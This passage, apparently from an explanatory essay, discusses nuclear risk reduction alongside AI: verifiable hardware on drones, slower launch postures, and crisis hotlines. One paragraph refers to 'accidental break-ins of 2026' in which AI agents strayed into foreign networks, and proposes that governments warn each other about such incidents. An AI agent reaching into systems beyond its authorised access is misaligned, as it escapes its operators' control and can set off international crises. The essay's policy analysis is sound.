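Hardware might one day make such promises easier to verify. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that could prove that a military drone needs a person's approval before it acts, but they ask what would stop the drone's owner from swapping the chip when war broke out. Nuclear missiles present the same problem, and their owners would be even less willing to let foreigners inspect them.

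### Slower launch postures

A nuclear state can give its leaders more time by taking missiles off high alert, storing warheads separately, or adopting a rule against launching on warning alone. If every ten minutes of checking exposed half of the remaining false alarms, only one in 64 would still look real after an hour. Someone faking a missile warning, who now needs to fool people for only a few minutes, would have to fool them for much longer.

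Slower launch postures protect against accidents, hasty leaders and small groups that try to trigger a launch. They also make missiles in silos easier to destroy, and AI may increase this risk by making attacks more accurate. The United States can accept this risk because its submarines could retaliate days later. North Korea has much less reason to believe that its weapons would survive, so it is unlikely to give up the option of launching quickly, even though a hasty launch is one of the things its neighbours fear most.

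Taking missiles off alert can also create a new danger. If two rivals had removed the warheads from their missiles and one began to put them back during a crisis, the other might think it was preparing to attack and rush to rearm too. Both would be safer if they had enough submarines or other hidden weapons that neither needed to rearm first. A state planning a surprise attack could also return its missiles to alert in secret unless others could inspect them.

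### Crisis communication

When a small group tries to set two nuclear powers against each other, a quick and believable denial may be the best defence. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written messages because officials thought speech was easier to misunderstand. Writing has a further advantage now that AI can imitate a leader's voice, though written messages also need protection against forgery.

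Governments could also agree to tell each other quickly when one of their AI agents strays into a foreign network. After the accidental break-ins of 2026, such a warning would be easier to believe. It would be more convincing still if the sender included records of what the agent had done and the two sides had exchanged similar warnings in calmer times.

A hotline doesn't reduce the number of weapons anyone has. A government about to attack could use it to lie, and a ruler who expected to be overthrown might not care what his enemy said. A hotline also fails if one side refuses to talk, as China did in February 2023 when the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.
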